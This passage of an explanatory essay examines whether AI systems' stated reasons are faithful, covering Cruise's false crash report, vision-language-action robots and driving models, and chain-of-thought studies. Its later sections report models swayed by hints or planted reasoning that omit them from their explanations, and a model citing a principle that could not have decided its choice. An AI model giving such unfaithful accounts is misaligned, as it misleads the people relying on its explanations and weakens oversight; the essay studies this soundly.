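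NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). Two months later, Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. It was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024) that required annual reports and cooperation with further investigations (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

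### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far didn't establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to an offence that requires intent.

Quinn Emanuel's view has some support, since a company that wanted to hide the dragging would hardly have sent one regulator the full video the same day, or played it repeatedly to city officials. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it heard second-hand that an employee had felt lucky when the DMV didn't ask about the movement. Cruise's admission is stronger evidence about the written report than about the meetings. Even so, a company facing prosecution has reasons to accept a charge it might have contested in court, and the admission doesn't show what any particular employee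 was thinking.

The woman's accident and the company's account of it need different remedies. Better tracking or a corrected map might have kept the car still, but neither would have made the first report mention the dragging. The car had already recorded its speed, its wheel slip and its classification of the collision as a side impact, and Cruise's engineers had much of this data on the first day. An ethical black box would have added little unless somebody outside the company could read it.

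### The Uber collision in Tempe

Five years earlier, on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published a similarly detailed reconstruction of how the car's interpretation of its surroundings changed.

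The car had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was crossing the road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, then waited one second before acting because Uber's engineers had programmed a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms.

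Classification played a larger part in Tempe than in San Francisco, where the woman's position mattered more. The two designs also handled doubt in opposite ways. Uber's car delayed braking in case the danger wasn't real, while Cruise's car moved without pausing to allow for possible danger. In both cases, an explanation that covered only what the car detected would leave out a decision its engineers had made long before the collision.

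### What companies have to report

Neither reconstruction came from routine crash reports. The main US requirement to report crashes of automated vehicles is an order that NHTSA issued in 2021. When Cruise filed its reports, the order covered any crash that caused injury or property damage if the automated system had been in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies had to report within a day and send updates after 10 and 30 days. In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order and, among other changes, gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

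A longer deadline might have helped Cruise's paralegal, but the company had the facts before he filed and still left them out of the ten-day update. Quinn Emanuel instead recommended that a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every report.

California's reporting rules also had a gap. The state had a collision form with space for a narrative, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. The car in the accident was operating under a deployment permit, so the company filed only a form with insurance information. On Cruise's reading, the DMV could expect a fuller written account of a crash if it involved an experimental car than if it involved one already carrying paying passengers.

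The federal order asked companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. That description is a report, in the sense used for the dog-walking robot, and a company could complete it truthfully without explaining why its car moved. Exponent needed the car's data, a multi-day inspection and repeated conversations with Cruise's engineers to explain that. Some newer driving systems write out their reasons as they go, which would make an explanation much easier to obtain, but it might not accurately reflect how the system chose its actions.

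## Robots that write out a plan before they move

A driving model may write "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" just before it plans to brake. NVIDIA develops a family of such models called Alpamayo and says their written reasoning can "explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions". NVIDIA (2026) has also presented Alpamayo as a way to guide robots. If the dog-walking robot ran on a model like this, it might write "Rescue the person" and then let go of the leash.

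The sentence the robot wrote explains its action only if it influenced what the gripper did. If so, the owner would have a reason in plain English, and the robot's clock would show that it wrote the reason before the dog was gone. Nobody would need to hire a consultancy to work out why the robot did it, as Cruise did with its car.

### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot. At each moment, it receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a spoken or written instruction, and it outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, add a part that outputs movements, and train the result on recordings of a robot doing tasks correctly. Training adjusts the model until it gives the highest probability to the recorded movements.

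A plain model of this kind goes straight from images to movements, so its output never includes a reason. It also tends to perform poorly on long tasks, because small errors add up. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning version, which writes before it moves. Given an instruction such as putting soup and butter in a basket, it writes a plan for the whole task, the steps it has finished and the step to do next. A special marker in its output then switches it from writing to moving, and another switches it back when it is time for the next step.

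To train this model, the researchers needed recordings with written plans. They used Google's Gemini model to divide videos of the demonstrations into steps and write a sentence for each, then checked the results by hand. During training, half of the penalty was for text that differed from Gemini's and half was for movements that differed from the demonstration.

Nothing in that penalty makes the words steer the movements. If o stands for what the robot observes, z for the text and a for the movement, the model works like this:

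π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The first factor on the right is the probability of writing the text given the observation. The second is the probability of the movement given the text and the observation. If the images alone are enough to predict what the demonstrator did, the model can ignore the text when predicting the movement and still keep both halves of the penalty low. A robot trained on hundreds of human dog walkers might see someone stumble near a van and both write "Rescue the person" and open its gripper, having learned the two responses separately.

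A robot that writes its explanation before it moves can't have made it up afterwards, but the explanation still may not have caused the movement. Another problem is that the training text comes from an observer who knows what happened. In another project, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini the path a car had driven and told it to justify the driving from the street scene without mentioning the path. A model trained on such text learns to produce what a well-informed bystander would say, much as the Frogger program learned from players' remarks.

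### Soup in the plan, cream cheese in the gripper

Sometimes the robot doesn't do what it wrote. In one example from Wu and colleagues, it plans to pick up the soup but takes the cream cheese. They call this mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the movements that follow the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The gap is a narrower idea than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because it concerns whether the robot carries out its plan, not whether the plan gives the real cause of what it did.

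On familiar tasks, the plans were reliable (always correct for the model trained on the smallest dataset), and most failures came from the movements. So the researchers added a check that runs while the robot works:

1. The robot writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that step. They differ because the model picks its movements partly at random.
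3. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, compares the scene at the start of the task with the predicted result and answers whether the robot would have completed the step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

They tested this in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Each robot attempted each task 50 times. These are the average success rates, in percent, for models trained on the largest dataset:

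| Test | No written plan | Written plan | Written plan with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Same tasks, reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Same tasks, objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Same tasks, other objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| Same tasks, new background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| Thirteen new combinations of learned skills | 16 | 38 | 53 |

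The check helped in every row. A rival method that chose between candidates by a learned estimate of success, without a written plan, had only 16% success on the new combinations, so choosing between candidates isn't enough by itself. The check can't help a model that has no good candidates. With the smallest training dataset, success on new combinations was 18% without the check and 16% with it.

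These figures overstate how well the method would work on a real robot, because the simulator that predicted the outcomes was a copy of the one the robot was working in. The robot could in effect try ten times and keep an attempt that had worked. A real robot would have to rely on a model of the world that is sometimes wrong. GPT-4o also misjudges whether a gripper is touching an object, and it takes 7 to 10 seconds to answer. Running the checks in the background hides most of that delay in a simulated kitchen, but it wouldn't if the robot were at a road crossing with a van approaching.

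The check makes the plan a better account of the robot's actions, because it gives the words some influence over the movements. If the dog-walking robot had written "Keep hold of the leash", GPT-4o should have rejected every candidate that dropped it, and the robot would have held on if at least one candidate did. But GPT-4o sees only the scene at the start and the predicted scene at the end. If the dog wrenched the leash free and the robot stumbled into the woman and knocked her clear, the end result would still match "Rescue the person".

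### Five links between the image and the movement

Foutter and colleagues distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning. The written plans in the LIBERO tests were functional, since robots mostly did better with them, but they were not necessarily faithful.

A faithful plan has to agree with the robot's movement. A robot that writes "Keep hold of the leash" and then lets go hasn't given its reason for letting go. But agreement isn't enough. The text may describe things that aren't there, or include a conclusion that doesn't follow, and still end in a decision that matches the movement. Even if every sentence is sensible, the model may have worked out the movement from the images without using the text.

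Their strictest standard, "mechanistic faithfulness", therefore requires an intervention. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a car's reasoning, the car has to turn right, even though the images still suggest going straight. They consider this impractical to train for directly, so they check whether five links in the reasoning hold. The table gives an invented leash version of each link, followed by the percentage of cases in which it held for three versions of a driving model, tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

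| Link | In the leash case | Trained on examples only | Also rewarded for accurate paths | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to description | There is a woman in front of a van | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Description to justification | The van makes it urgent to reach her | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Justification to decision | So the robot decides to let go and run | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
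| Decision to movement | It lets go and runs | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Justification to movement | It runs towards her and not somewhere else | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| All five | | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

The reward for consistency came from Pinocchio, a smaller model that the researchers trained to judge each link. With this reward, the paths had an average error of 4.32, slightly higher than the 4.17 from rewarding accuracy alone.

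The link from justification to decision almost always held, even in the least trained version. In all three versions, the two weakest links were from image to description and from justification to movement. A careful reader of such an account might notice a justification that doesn't follow from the description, but can't check the two weakest links without seeing the images and the movements.

Pinocchio, the best model, was trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also scored the final results, which may have given Pinocchio an advantage. Gemini was still a reasonable judge, agreeing with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. A rival model, trained with rewards from a different judge for reasoning like an expert, did better on the first two links and reached 57.5% on all five.

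The link from image to description is also an odd test of faithfulness, because a failure there may only mean that the robot had a false belief. The robot that mistook a cardboard figure for a woman would fail this test, yet "Rescue the person" could still be its real reason for letting go. Foutter and colleagues argue that a mechanistically faithful model must pass all five checks, but their argument assumes that the model carries out each step correctly.

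They acknowledge that passing isn't proof either, because a model can write a perfectly consistent account and still compute its movements some other way. To get closer to causes, they had Gemini paint a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 of the German scenes. They then asked whether each model's reasoning and path responded appropriately:

| Model | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, with the hazard as the stated cause |
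|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, the model rewarded for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield and steered without slowing.

Foutter and colleagues report that their model did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on the strictest measure. That is about five successes against three in 66 scenes, too few to make much of the difference. More importantly, their model's path responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes, but in roughly 16 of those its reasoning didn't properly account for the response. The researchers also warn that none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training.

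### Putting different words in the model's mouth

Alpamayo has a language part that writes a "chain of causation" linking a driving decision to its cause, and an "action expert" that plans the car's path for about the next six seconds. Its developers rewarded the model when the written reasoning matched the planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that this training improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

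That figure measures agreement, which can improve without the words having any more influence on the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can draw on everything the language part has stored, including its processed images and the car's recent motion as well as the sentence, so it can choose a path without relying on the sentence. Foutter and colleagues also had an annotator compare 200 of Alpamayo's explanations from before and after the reward training. The paths often became more accurate even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

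For the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA reports a reasoning score of 0.433 on one benchmark and an average error of 0.911 metres for the best of six predicted paths. A model could do well on both without using its reasoning to choose a path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about separate scores in general.

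Manalu and colleagues tested the connection by editing the reasoning of four driving models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They kept the images the same and had each model plan a path from the altered text. In some edits they deleted the sentence or replaced it with rows of dots. In others they changed its meaning, for example by swapping left and right, denying any need to stop, or inserting a decision from another scene.

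A model might react to any change of wording, so they also tried a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = change in path after the altered sentence − change in path after the paraphrase

In an invented example, the path moves by 1.2 metres when "nudge right" replaces "nudge left", and by 1 metre after a rewording that keeps the meaning. The change in meaning then accounts for only 0.2 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out the cameras. In all four models, this moved the paths much more than changing the meaning of the reasoning did.

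They then erased the object the model had named as its reason in each scene, such as a stopped truck, from the images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5 and 268 named by two other models. If the truck was the real reason, both the sentence and the path should change once it is gone. They concluded from both experiments that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

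*VLADriveBench* (2026) found much stronger effects in one of the same models, Alpamayo 1.5, by inserting sentences into its reasoning as it drove along an empty simulated street. When the inserted text described an imaginary car, the model covered 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise did, a difference of about a third of the route. On another empty road, it kept getting stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With an inserted instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, which *VLADriveBench* attributes to differences in reward training.

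These findings can be reconciled. Blanking a car's cameras is so drastic that an effect can be small in comparison and still matter on the road. The simulator's streets were also empty and unlike anything in Alpamayo's training. With little useful information in the images, the model may have relied more on its own text. If so, the written reason would have the least influence on a busy street, where the images contain much more information relevant to driving.

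*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites another result as evidence that the written reasoning affects the driving. When researchers disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data, its path changed 5.3 times as much in cases where its reasoning changed too. But a bigger disturbance could change both the reasoning and the path without the reasoning affecting the path.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some researchers would rather robots did not plan in words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A step like "pick up the bottle" stays the same through many separate movements, so it gives little guidance on what the arm should do in the next tenth of a second.

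Their model reasons in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and never turns them into text. Before each stretch of 16 movement steps, it produces up to two of these "thoughts" and uses them throughout that stretch. During training, a second copy of the model, whose settings lag slightly behind the first, has to plan the right movements from the same vectors. This is meant to keep the model from producing vectors that no other copy could use. The designers also removed some of the ways the model could plan movements without using the vectors, although the part that plans movements still receives the images.

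On two real robots, the method raised average success on parts of tasks by 40.4% and 26.3% compared with a strong model that doesn't use such vectors. The vectors also seem to change with the scene. In one trial, a robot was about to pick up a pair of green socks on its left when somebody threw them to its right. In a plot, the vectors moved from the pattern for socks on the left towards the pattern for socks on the right.

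That plot could help an engineer but not the owner of a lost dog. A data recorder in the dog-walking robot would store a few hundred numbers for the moment the robot let go. The company would need another program to translate them into an answer, and would then have to test whether the translation was faithful. The numbers may well be closer to the robot's real reasons than any sentence it could have written, but they aren't an account until somebody can read them.

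### HEXAR: one explainer for each part of the robot

Another approach is to build the robot from separate parts and explain each in whatever way suits it. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) did this with TIAGo, a wheeled robot set up to help people in a flat. The robot had a task planner and four skills: finding its way between rooms, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. Each had its own explainer. One language model answered questions about the plan, and another used the navigation logs to explain how the robot found its way. A fixed template explained cases where speech ran out of time. For requests for help, the researchers adapted their earlier method for behaviour trees, which states what would have had to be different.

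When someone asks a question, a selector first checks whether a skill failed or a plan was invalid. If so, it passes the question to the matching explainer. If not, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

The researchers arranged 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the way or a person who refuses to help. They ran each with three different instructions and asked three questions about every run, which made 180 questions. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version that ran every explainer and merged the answers:

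| | HEXAR | All explainers merged | One language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Gave the root cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

In one run, the robot hadn't fetched a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables navigation. HEXAR gave that reason. The merged version gave it too, but falsely added that the robot had planned its route wrongly.

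The study has an advantage over most experiments on robots' reasons because the researchers caused the problems themselves. They knew the right answers, so they didn't have to ask whether people found the explanations convincing. Three of them marked the explanations without knowing which system had produced each one. Still, they built the explainers for situations much like the ones they tested, and a robot in an unfamiliar home would face situations they hadn't anticipated.

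HEXAR would explain a faulty gripper well if the gripper reported its fault. It would do less well if the robot let go because it had mistaken a cardboard figure for a woman, since no part would have reported a failure and a full explanation would need both the vision software and the planner. The general design allows several explainers at once, but the tested version picks only one. If a single vision-language-action model controlled the robot from camera to gripper, HEXAR would have hardly any separate parts to draw an explanation from.

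### Testing "Rescue the person"

Suppose that the dog-walking robot does run on such a model, and that it wrote "Rescue the person" just before the leash fell. To find out whether that was its reason, the company would have to run at least these tests:

1. Check the recorder to see whether the gripper opened on command, after the robot had written the sentence. If it opened by itself, the sentence is irrelevant.
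2. Check that the robot then ran towards the woman.
3. Replay the same images with a different sentence, such as "Keep hold of the leash and shout a warning". If the sentence steered the robot, the gripper should now stay closed. A paraphrase such as "Save the woman" should make no difference.
4. Erase the woman from the images and let the robot start again. It should neither write the sentence nor let go.
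5. Put the woman back and vary other possible causes, such as how hard the dog was pulling. The robot should still let go when the dog is calm, and it should hold on when the dog pulls and nobody is in danger.

The company would have to run each replay many times, because the model's words and movements are partly random. Suppose the robot lets go in 95 of 100 replays with its own sentence, and in 90 with the sentence about holding on. Then the words made little difference. But if it almost never lets go once the woman is erased, and the dog's pulling has no effect, her danger was still the cause. The robot's sentence would be true even though it had little effect on the action, and most owners would probably accept it. An engineer would be less satisfied, because a robot that doesn't act on its words may not always write the right reason.

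If the number fell from 95 to 10 when the sentence changed, the owner could be fairly confident that the robot let go because of what it wrote. The company would still need the erased images to find out why the robot wrote that.

To run these replays, the company would have to keep the sentence, every image the model used, the robot's recent movements and the exact version of the software. The draft standard for the ethical black box suggests storing far too few pictures for this. Running the same tests on staged crossings before renting the robot out would be cheaper, but would show only how far its sentences can usually be trusted.

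The owner may also notice that "Rescue the person" doesn't mention her dog. To learn whether the robot gave the dog any weight, the company could replay the scene with heavier traffic, so that a loose dog was more likely to die, and with the woman in less and less danger. If the robot let go just as readily every time, it had a reason to save the woman but had never weighed that reason against the danger to the dog.

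## Language models that give reasons for their own choices

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave a small language model short profiles of six films and asked which one fitted a question about which film's director had died later. The model picked *Nootrukku Nooru*. When Rastogi asked which film it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 silent film, "because the profile does not mention the director's death."

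This reason is unusually easy to test. Rastogi added a sentence to the silent film's profile saying that its director had died in 2010, and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its first choice. In this case, then, the missing date seems to have mattered. (The added date was false, but the model had only complained that the profile didn't give one.)

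The basic test of a stated reason is to change only the factor it names and see whether the choice changes. Engineers can test a robot's written plan the same way, by erasing the woman it mentions from the robot's camera images. The irrelevant sentence serves as a control, because any edit might disturb the model, whatever the edit is about.

### What happened in the other 1,263 cases

Rastogi ran the test on 1,264 items in which six small models, free to download, chose between films or between people. The models always produced their most probable next word, so repeating a question gave the same answer.

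In the first version, three models chose among four options. In 25 of about 380 usable items, the model switched to the rejected rival when Rastogi supplied the missing fact but not when the added sentence was irrelevant. The reverse happened in 7. This difference was statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons (p = .021). The corresponding counts were 10 and 6 for three other models, and 32 and 15 for the original three when they had six options. Neither of those differences was significant after correction.

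If a model really requires a date of death, supplying one should also help a third film that lacks it, even if the model never mentioned that film. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect this effect. In the first version, the count was 17 against 6, which wasn't significant after correction either.

So the named fact made a difference in only a small share of cases. That doesn't prove the other explanations false. Someone who rejects a plumber for having no van may still prefer another plumber after the first one buys a van, because the van was only one consideration. But in about 32% of the rejections that named something specific, the explanation was wrong, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

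The strongest result came from a sentence unrelated to the reason the model gave. With six options, the model switched to the rival it had named more often when Rastogi added the irrelevant sentence to that rival than it switched to the third option when the same sentence was added there (36 against 9, p = .0008). Perhaps the rival was the model's second choice, and almost any change to a second choice can make the model switch to it. Without the irrelevant sentences, a researcher would have counted some of these switches as evidence that the stated reason mattered.

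Rastogi also found that an early version of the scoring program had misread 17.1% of the answers that could be checked, because it recorded the option a model had just rejected as the one the model chose. This error would have led the study to report six significant results instead of four. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

### Two scores from 100 street scenes

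Most researchers use one of two other tests. In an invented example that illustrates both, the company that rents out the dog-walking robot describes 100 street scenes to the robot's language model and asks it to answer "let go" or "hold on" for each one and explain why.

To test for hidden influences, the company asks again and adds, "The manager thinks the robot should hold on." Suppose this changes 40 of the answers, and 10 of the 40 new explanations mention the manager. The model has then disclosed the influence in 25% of those cases. The 60 unchanged answers don't count, because the manager's opinion made no visible difference to them.

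To test whether explanations help with prediction, the company makes a slightly different version of each scene, such as one with a slower van. An observer who has seen only the model's first answer correctly guesses what it will do in the new scene 70 times out of 100. When the observer also sees the explanation, this rises to 79. The observer makes 9 fewer mistakes out of the original 30, so the score is 30%.

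A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. If the manager's opinion never appears in the new scenes, an observer can predict the answers well from explanations that leave it out.

### Hints that models used and didn't mention

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 how badly models could do on the first kind of test. They gave language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their explanations, they almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever answer it had led them to.

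Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to mention what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of these models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, by adding hints to the questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

The result depends on which text researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from reasoning models that hints had swayed:

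| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of swayed answers |
|---|---|
| In its thinking and its answer | 32.4% |
| Only in its thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

More than half of these influences appeared in the models' thinking but not in their answers. The study found these mentions by keyword search, so some may refer to the hint without indicating that it had any effect. Still, a company that wants to know why its robot dropped a leash should keep the robot's thinking as well as its reply to the owner.

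In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted text in the models' reasoning. This reliably changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned the planted text when asked what had influenced them. One model, Qwen3-235B, disclosed plausible planted text about 71% of the time, but disclosed extreme text, which an investigator would presumably most want to know about, only 17.9% of the time.

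The form of a hint also affects how often a model mentions it. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested two older models on mathematics and logic problems. GPT-4o acknowledged 5% to 16% of hints, depending on the set of problems, and Gemini 2 Flash 22% to 56%. Both mentioned a hint more often when it was an equation than when it gave the answer. This may be because a model has to write an equation down to work through it, but can copy an answer without comment. If so, chains of thought will tend to leave out the influences that are simple enough to act on directly.

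In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted it. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants doesn't know which details sway the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method that searches for such details in decisions about interviews, loans and university places. The method reports a detail as a hidden bias if changing it shifts the decisions by more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

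### Predicting a model's next answer

Tests with planted hints are becoming less useful because newer models are influenced by the hints less often. When a model ignores a hint, the test can't show how honestly it would have explained the hint's influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

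The paper uses prediction instead. Its researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three were medical, three concerned income, bank marketing and whether an employee would soon leave, and the seventh contained dilemmas in which a driverless car must kill one group or another. Outside the dilemmas, both cases in a pair were real cases from the data, and they differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Using real cases avoids patients no doctor would see.

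Eighteen models answered the first case in each pair and explained their answers. Five models, four of them also among the eighteen, acted as observers and predicted the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the observers' mistakes that the explanation corrected:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

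For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the score is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. A score of 0 means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means that they made the predictions worse. Here are five of the eighteen models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Score | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
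| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All eighteen models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't consistently better. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more helpful than the chain of thought, perhaps because it was about a fifth as long and named only the factors the model presented as important. This is consistent with the finding that thinking reveals more hints, since an observer can predict well without knowing everything.

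The last column counts explanations after which all five observers predicted wrongly. One came from GPT-5.2, in a case where a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, so that going straight on would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

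IMMANUEL, the robot head that discusses dilemmas, can at least compute its verdict from the principle it names. The principle GPT-5.2 gave can't have decided this case, because applying it leads to the same answer whichever group stands in front of the car. GPT-5.2's choice depended on something about the men and women that its explanation omitted.

The moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven sets, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Some models had negative scores. With explanations from Gemma 3 12B, the observers made about 30% more mistakes on the dilemmas than without them. A good score on medical questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will explain a robot's ethical choices well.

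In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The results don't point mainly to models hiding prejudice. The researchers think that models mostly struggle to put into words how they use complicated information.

### How much of this is self-knowledge?

An explanation might help an observer without revealing anything about the model. Without explanations, one observer expected the answer to change in 35% of the cases where it stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from leading the observer to expect the same answer, which any confident text might do. The two strongest observers also gained only about 5 percentage points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

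To find out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models are one family, for example, and the Claude 4.5 models are another. The substitutes worked nearly as well. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3 percentage points.

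The researchers treat this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the differences are statistically solid. The Gemma models also had a small advantage, although they don't write a chain of thought to consult. But about nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a substitute model that knew nothing about the one it was explaining. The substitute's explanations may still have been correct, since two models that reject a loan because of the applicant's debts can each explain the other's decision. Such explanations would be least useful for a model with unusual reasons, which is when an investigator most needs an explanation.

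Arnold and colleagues object to treating good prediction as explanation, since one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow even though the shadow doesn't explain the height. The objection has less force here, because the observer has to predict what happens when the details of a case change. Someone who thought that shadows cause height would wrongly predict that the flagpole's height changes when the sun moves. But the reason given in an explanation can still be a detail that merely tends to accompany the real cause, especially if the data include few cases where one occurs without the other.

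All the questions had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone. The researchers warn that an average score can't guarantee that any particular explanation is faithful, and the dog's owner is asking about just one. Even if the company told her that its robot's explanations correct a third of an observer's mistakes, she would still have to ask for tests on the scene in which the robot lost her dog.

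### Do these tests suit language models at all?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. Many of the tests change part of the input and watch the output. The paper gives three reasons for distrusting the results:

- The same model can give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer may mean nothing.
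- Models react to trivial changes. Removing a comma can alter an answer, and so can asking for an explanation.
- A model may rely on general knowledge instead of the text in front of it. Some models still judge a review as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling.

The first two are good reasons to design tests carefully. Rastogi dealt with the first by making the models' output repeatable, and with the second by adding irrelevant sentences. The placement of those sentences had an effect, so the worry about trivial changes is justified, but it took a test that changed the input to show this.

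The third reason partly supports the tests. If a model explains its judgment of a review by citing the word "dreadful" but gives the same judgment without that word, the paper accepts that the explanation has a problem. This isn't conclusive, because a second word might have been enough by itself. The paper also objects that artificially altered texts can contain patterns that a model exploits. Pairs of real cases largely avoid this problem, but the paper deliberately excludes prediction tests, so it doesn't address the strongest opposing results.

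The paper's more basic objection is that a model has no access to the process behind its answers, since it produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and the self-explanation advantage counts against the strongest form of this claim, though the advantage is small. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the same month, includes a framework for evaluating the tests themselves, which is probably the best way to settle the dispute.

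In the meantime, the position paper recommends paying more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions. A doctor can treat a model's explanation as an argument for a diagnosis and check it against the patient's results. The argument may be sound even if it didn't produce the model's answer. This makes sense while somebody still has a decision to make. But the dog's owner is asking why the robot already let go, and she wouldn't learn that from a sound argument for letting go. The paper doesn't claim otherwise, and it says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

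### Training a model to name what influenced it

Models that don't disclose what influenced their choices could perhaps be trained to do so. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

One example is a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, wanted to help or to take the credit. A model might answer that he wanted to help, but if the question says he "secretly" stayed late, it might answer that he wanted the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the word "secretly" if adding it changed the answer, and leave it out if it didn't.

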